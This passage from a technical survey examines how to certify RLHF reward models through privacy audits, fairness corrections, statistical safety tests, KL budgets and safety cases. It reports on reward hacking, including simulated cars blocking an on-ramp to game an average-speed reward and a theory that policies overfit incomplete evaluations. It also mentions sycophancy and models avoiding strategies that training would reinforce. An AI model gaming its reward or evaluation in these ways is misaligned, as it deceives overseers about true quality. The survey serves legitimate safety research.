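| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

PPO and GRPO used the same reward model, but toxicity on BOLD fell by 9 percent with one and 52 percent with the other. Any certificate on that reward model would have been the same in both runs. The starting policy also mattered. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model, all three methods lowered its accuracy on BBQ, even though the reward model's data included sentences from that benchmark.

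Corrections for other kinds of bias have carried over to trained policies. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the last layer of a reward model to reduce its preference for features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Policies trained on the edited reward with GRPO were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a separate language model rated their quality about the same. The study addressed reward bias in Ouyang and colleagues' broad sense and did not compare demographic groups.

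In October 2026, Demir and colleagues reported that standard reinforcement learning improved the overall quality of answers but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups. Part of the explanation is that their reward model, from the Skywork family, gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that was the same for all of them would cancel out. But the bonus was larger for responses that the policy had written for those prompts, and that difference does not cancel.

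Their remedy changes policy training and keeps the existing reward model. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for the answer. When the difference does not matter, training also pushes the average rewards of the two sets of answers closer together. Bradley-Terry rewards have no common scale across prompts, so comparing those averages directly would be unreliable. In the final version of the method, a program therefore rewrites the answers to the male prompt so that they refer to a woman, and the reward model scores both sets under the female prompt. The method then repeats the comparison under the male prompt.

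The method reduced the differences between paired answers while preserving overall quality, and the policies still adapted their answers when demographic details were relevant. Making the better set of answers worse would also satisfy its objective, so the method depends on the ordinary reward to maintain quality. *EQPO* (2025) addresses the same risk for clinical models trained with reinforcement learning by checking whether gains for minority groups come at the expense of majority groups.

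## Whether to certify the reward model, the training run or the final policy

Demir and colleagues kept a biased reward model and corrected its effect during policy training. A developer could instead have certified a fairer reward model or tested the finished policy for gaps between groups. The best choice depends on which property the developer wants to guarantee. A proof about the reward model can establish privacy, but tests of the policy cannot. To find out how often the policy fails, the developer can test it directly, since a proof about the reward model would establish this only with limits on the training run.

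### One private reward model, many policies

Limits on data influence are best certified on the reward model, because post-processing extends them to every policy trained with it. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies on one reward model with ε = 1. If nothing else in the training uses the protected comparisons, the 20 policies together satisfy ε = 1. If the developer instead trained each policy directly on those comparisons at ε = 1, simple addition would give a total of ε = 20.

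Testing the policy's answers cannot replace this proof, because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of a single policy. Suppose procedure A ignores its data and always returns the policy π, while procedure B returns π if the data contain Alice's comparison and a different policy if they don't. When Alice's comparison is present, both procedures return π, so an auditor sees the same answers to every prompt even though A has ε = 0 and B has no finite ε.

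Running the whole training procedure many times is of limited help in certifying it. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, study an auditor who can run a procedure on any dataset but cannot look inside it. They prove that no number of runs can verify differential privacy with δ = 0, because an output too rare to appear in the tests may still reveal a record. With a positive δ, the number of runs needed per dataset grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which is too many to be practical for a neural network. They also prove that verifying a guarantee takes at least as many runs as breaking the privacy of a procedure that clearly lacks it, so a guarantee that outsiders can verify with few runs is a weak one.

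### What a privacy audit can find

A privacy audit looks for evidence that a procedure leaks more than its proof allows. It gives a lower bound on ε, whereas a guarantee is an upper bound. Audits are still useful because proofs and code can contain mistakes. In *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library for such audits, a failed test is grounds to reject the guarantee, but a passed test is not enough to accept it.

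Traditional audits of differential privacy train hundreds or thousands of models. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) analyse a method that needs only one in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* The auditor decides at random which of many records to include, trains the model, and guesses from the result which ones were included. If the training procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a higher success rate is evidence of a larger ε. By their formula, 100 correct guesses out of 100 show with 95 percent confidence that ε is at least 3.5. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take about 8,900 correct guesses with no mistakes.

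Keinan and colleagues describe three procedures that can escape a one-run audit even though they have no finite ε. The first publishes one randomly chosen record, so the auditor learns nothing about the others. The second publishes the whole dataset with a small probability, so it probably won't do so in a single run. The third publishes whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Anyone who knows all but one of the entries can work out the missing one, but the auditor does not know the others.

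An audited ε can also be far below the proved one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual examples during training. On a broad set of existing audits, the measured ε fell to about 0, while the proved bound stayed the same. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the true ε is smaller than the proved bound or the audits miss something, and they say that the audited figure is not a formal guarantee. For ordinary DP-SGD, some earlier audits came within 30 percent of the proved value, so a developer with a proved ε of 8 can't assume that the true ε is much lower.

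A good audit plants invented records, known as canaries, in the run that produces the final model. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated canaries with a language model at a high sampling temperature, so the text was unusual but still readable. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on Enron emails and compared 3,000 planted canaries with 3,000 unused ones. They also audited text written by the fine-tuned model by training a second model on it and checking whether that model assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to the unused ones. This method could suit a policy that outsiders know only through its answers. A developer could plant invented comparisons in the reward model's data and look for their influence in the policy's answers.

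An attacker can often guess which answer people prefer without seeing any training labels, so audits of preference data need an extra control. Jiang and colleagues compare their attack on the trained policy with the same guesses from a model that never saw the labels. Only success beyond that baseline suggests a leak. Audits can also reveal differences between methods that both have formal guarantees. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested DPO models on 1,000 training comparisons and 1,000 unused ones. The attack did little better than chance on models trained on private synthetic comparisons, but ordinary private fine-tuning did not stop it sufficiently.

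### Testing the policy that people use

The finished policy is the natural thing to test for behaviour, because the test includes the effects of every reward model, training stage and bug, and the tester doesn't need to know about any of them.

Suppose the policy answers 3,000 prompts, drawn independently from the prompts it will face, and never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.0998 percent. The failure rate is therefore below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At a million prompts a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures. Establishing a limit of one in a million with the same confidence would require about three million prompts without a failure.

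The bound on the policy's failure rate applies only to the distribution of prompts used in the test. If coding questions made up 1 percent of the test, and the policy failed on 10 percent of them and on nothing else, its overall failure rate would be 0.1 percent. If coding questions then grew to half of all prompts, the rate would rise to about 5 percent. People who deliberately search for prompts that cause failures can raise it further.

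The bound also requires the judge to recognize every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent. Choosing among many candidates also weakens the bound. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing, so if 20 such policies are each tested on fresh prompts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

### RLHF with a safety test at the end

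Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a statistical test into the training method. They use a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model, trained on comparisons of which answer is more harmful. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Set some prompts aside for the final test.
2. Train the policy to raise the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold τ.
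3. Let the policy answer the prompts set aside, and compute an upper confidence limit on its average cost. Return the policy if the limit is below the threshold. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

With m test answers whose costs have standard deviation s, the limit is

average cost + t × s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the allowed error probability δ. The method returns a policy whose true average cost is above the threshold with probability at most δ. The proof treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and assumes that users' prompts have the same distribution as the test prompts.

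In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. This is barely enough to confirm that the failure rate is at most δ, since 30 successes give a 95 percent upper limit of 9.5 percent. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost without a safety margin or a final test. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples. With one run per threshold, both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times.

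The guarantee is about the cost model's scores, so it depends on another learned model scoring the policy's answers correctly. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because comparisons determine only differences in cost, not its absolute level. Safe RLHF helps give zero a meaning by adding training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

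A policy can also pass a test of average cost while causing rare but serious harm. Suppose 1 percent of answers have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of −0.2. The average is −0.098, and with 4,000 test answers and δ = 0.1, the upper limit is typically about −0.08, so the policy passes at a threshold of 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of its average.

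HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, which means it returns a solution only if that solution passes a statistical test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. A developer can still apply the test to that policy, but if the policy fails, the test does not provide a safer one.

### What control of the training run adds

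A test covers one version of a policy, and developers keep training. A KL budget, meaning a cap on how far the new policy may move from a tested one, limits how quickly the result becomes outdated. Let p be the failure rate of the tested policy, q that of the new policy and D the KL divergence of the new policy from the tested one, averaged over prompts. Grouping all answers into failures and successes cannot increase the divergence, so

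q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

The table starts from p = 0.1 percent.

| KL budget D (nats) | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

These limits hold for any reward model, including one that rewards failures. They are useful for small updates, but after a full training run a fresh test is far more informative. The developer also has to estimate D from samples, which can be hard when a few rare answers have very large probability ratios.

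A certificate on the reward model cannot establish how the policy will behave unless the training run is also controlled. In the earlier example with one overrated answer in 10,000, lowering β from 2 to 1 made that answer go from rare to the policy's usual choice, even though the reward model stayed the same. Collecting new labels on the policy's own answers, or reweighting old labels, helps keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Developers also need records of which data went into which model, so they can add up privacy losses and find every model that a deletion request affects.

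A theorem about a KL penalty does not cover a run whose code computes the KL term incorrectly, so the training code needs checking as well. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes such a bug in the GRPO code of TRL, a widely used open-source library. A correction to the KL term should have used a separate probability ratio for each token, but the code used the average over the whole answer. The gradients were wrong, yet the training loss fell as usual and the evaluation scores appeared to improve. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3.

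Developers can also correct the reward between training runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a hand-written reward. The method trains a policy on it, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, fits a correction to add to the reward, and repeats. The loss keeps the correction small where the original reward already ranked the behaviour correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising the reward of the better one.

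The experiments covered four simulated tasks without language: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In the traffic task, the original reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that other cars could not slow the motorway down. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. On average over three runs, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end. The preferences came from a simulation of the true reward, not from people.

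A repaired reward can still fail under more optimization. When the researchers trained on it for longer than they had during the repairs, the traffic and pandemic results stayed the same or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The proof that the optimal policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy assumes noise-free preferences, but the simulated preferences were noisy. The proof also applies only once further repairs stop changing the policy.

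### The argument that evaluation is never complete

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no such repair can be final. They assume that quality has N dimensions, that evaluation covers only K of them, that training makes the policy respond to evaluation, and that the policy has limited effort to spend. If w is a dimension's true importance and r its weight in the reward, the policy behaves as if the dimension had weight

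λr + (1 − λ)w if evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the policy. The dimensions that the evaluation misses lose weight relative to the others, so the policy puts too little effort into them and true quality falls below the best possible level.

The theorem proves that there is a loss but doesn't show that it is large. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, evaluation covers only one of them, with r = w, and quality is the square root of effort. At λ = 0.5, the policy splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly, and total quality is 5 percent lower. At λ = 0.1, the split is 55 to 45 and total quality is about 0.1 percent lower.

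To predict reward hacking, Wang and Huang propose an index that divides the policy's weight for a dimension by w. They state that a covered dimension gets too much effort only if its index is above 1. The example is also a counterexample to this claim, because its covered dimension has an index of exactly 1 and gets 80 percent of the effort instead of 50.

One objection to Wang and Huang's argument is that a single reward model can judge an answer as a whole. They reply that a single score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled. But in their model the designer's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, so a reward equal to that sum would cause no distortion. Reward hacking therefore depends on errors in the score and not on how many numbers the evaluator returns. Wang and Huang accept that their argument fails when evaluation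 covers every dimension, as may happen in formal verification, and that it weakens when the missed dimensions improve along with the covered ones.

They expect the problem to grow as policies use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. With five checks per tool, a developer covers 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. These percentages count all dimensions equally, although many of the missed ones may hardly matter. The proof also assumes that lower coverage means more distortion, which the first theorem does not show.

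### Safety cases and legal duties

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can combine a proof about a reward model with records of the training run and tests of the policy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how such claims connect. Their example is an AI research assistant trained through debates between two copies of a model, and the argument has four main claims:

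1. Training has nearly reached the best strategies for the debate game.
2. With those strategies, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate in use below a slightly larger limit ε.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at rate ε without unacceptable harm.

In this argument, ε is an error rate, not a privacy parameter. Each claim depends on the one before it, so a proof of the second is useless if training stopped far from the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because a model might avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce.

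For a reward model, the corresponding chain starts with its error on stated answers, followed by a limit on how far the policy moves, the policy's behaviour, and how much harm is acceptable in its use. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) gives each guarantee its own module in the safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that evidence about a component must state its assumptions and guarantees in terms that neighbouring components can use, and calls for better ways to reassess a system when one component changes.

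Some safety researchers distrust this division into parts. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. They also object to relying on tests at release, arguing that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they don't crash when tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that an outside supplier may update a model without warning, so the version in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

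The fairness examples support this distrust for guarantees about behaviour, since a fair reward model could produce an unfair policy. The distrust is less justified for guarantees about data influence, because composition and post-processing rules specify exactly how privacy guarantees combine, provided that the safety case includes every route from the data to the policy.

European law mostly regulates released models, but it also requires developers to document how they made them. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market, and Article 2 exempts earlier research and development. An internal reward model therefore needs no separate approval. However, Annex XI requires the released model's documentation to describe its training methods, its data and, where applicable, what the model is designed to optimize for. This description includes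 the reward model. The right to erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data whether or not a company has released anything, so an erasure request can cover personal data in the comparisons used to train an internal reward model.

### What a reward-model certificate should state

A developer using someone else's reward model needs to know when its guarantees apply. Four entries would cover most of the conditions in the theorems. The table gives an invented example for a reward model with scores between 0 and 1.

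| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Data covered | 33,000 comparisons, one per person, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for each person. Fine-tuning data and policy-training prompts are not covered. |
| Answer distribution | Answers by reference policy version 4 to English customer-service prompts. Root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. |
| Optimization limit | Coverage factor of at most 2.9 relative to those answers. |
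| Expiry | A new reference policy, a new kind of prompt, a change in labelling rules or 12 months, whichever comes first. |

With these entries, a developer can multiply the root-mean-square error by the coverage factor to show that the reward model misjudges the policy's answers by at most 0.29 on average. Best-of-16 stays within the limit if no answers tie. So does the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.47 or above, though an actual training run may not reach that optimum. A policy can have a small KL divergence and still have a very large coverage factor, so the certificate should limit the coverage factor directly or name the methods and settings that keep it small.

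The expiry conditions affect the certificate's entries differently. A new reference policy makes the error figure out of date but leaves the privacy guarantee intact, unless the new policy was trained on the protected comparisons. Deletion requests use up part of the privacy guarantee, so the certificate should include the number of deletions allowed before the developer has to retrain the reward model and every policy that depends on it.
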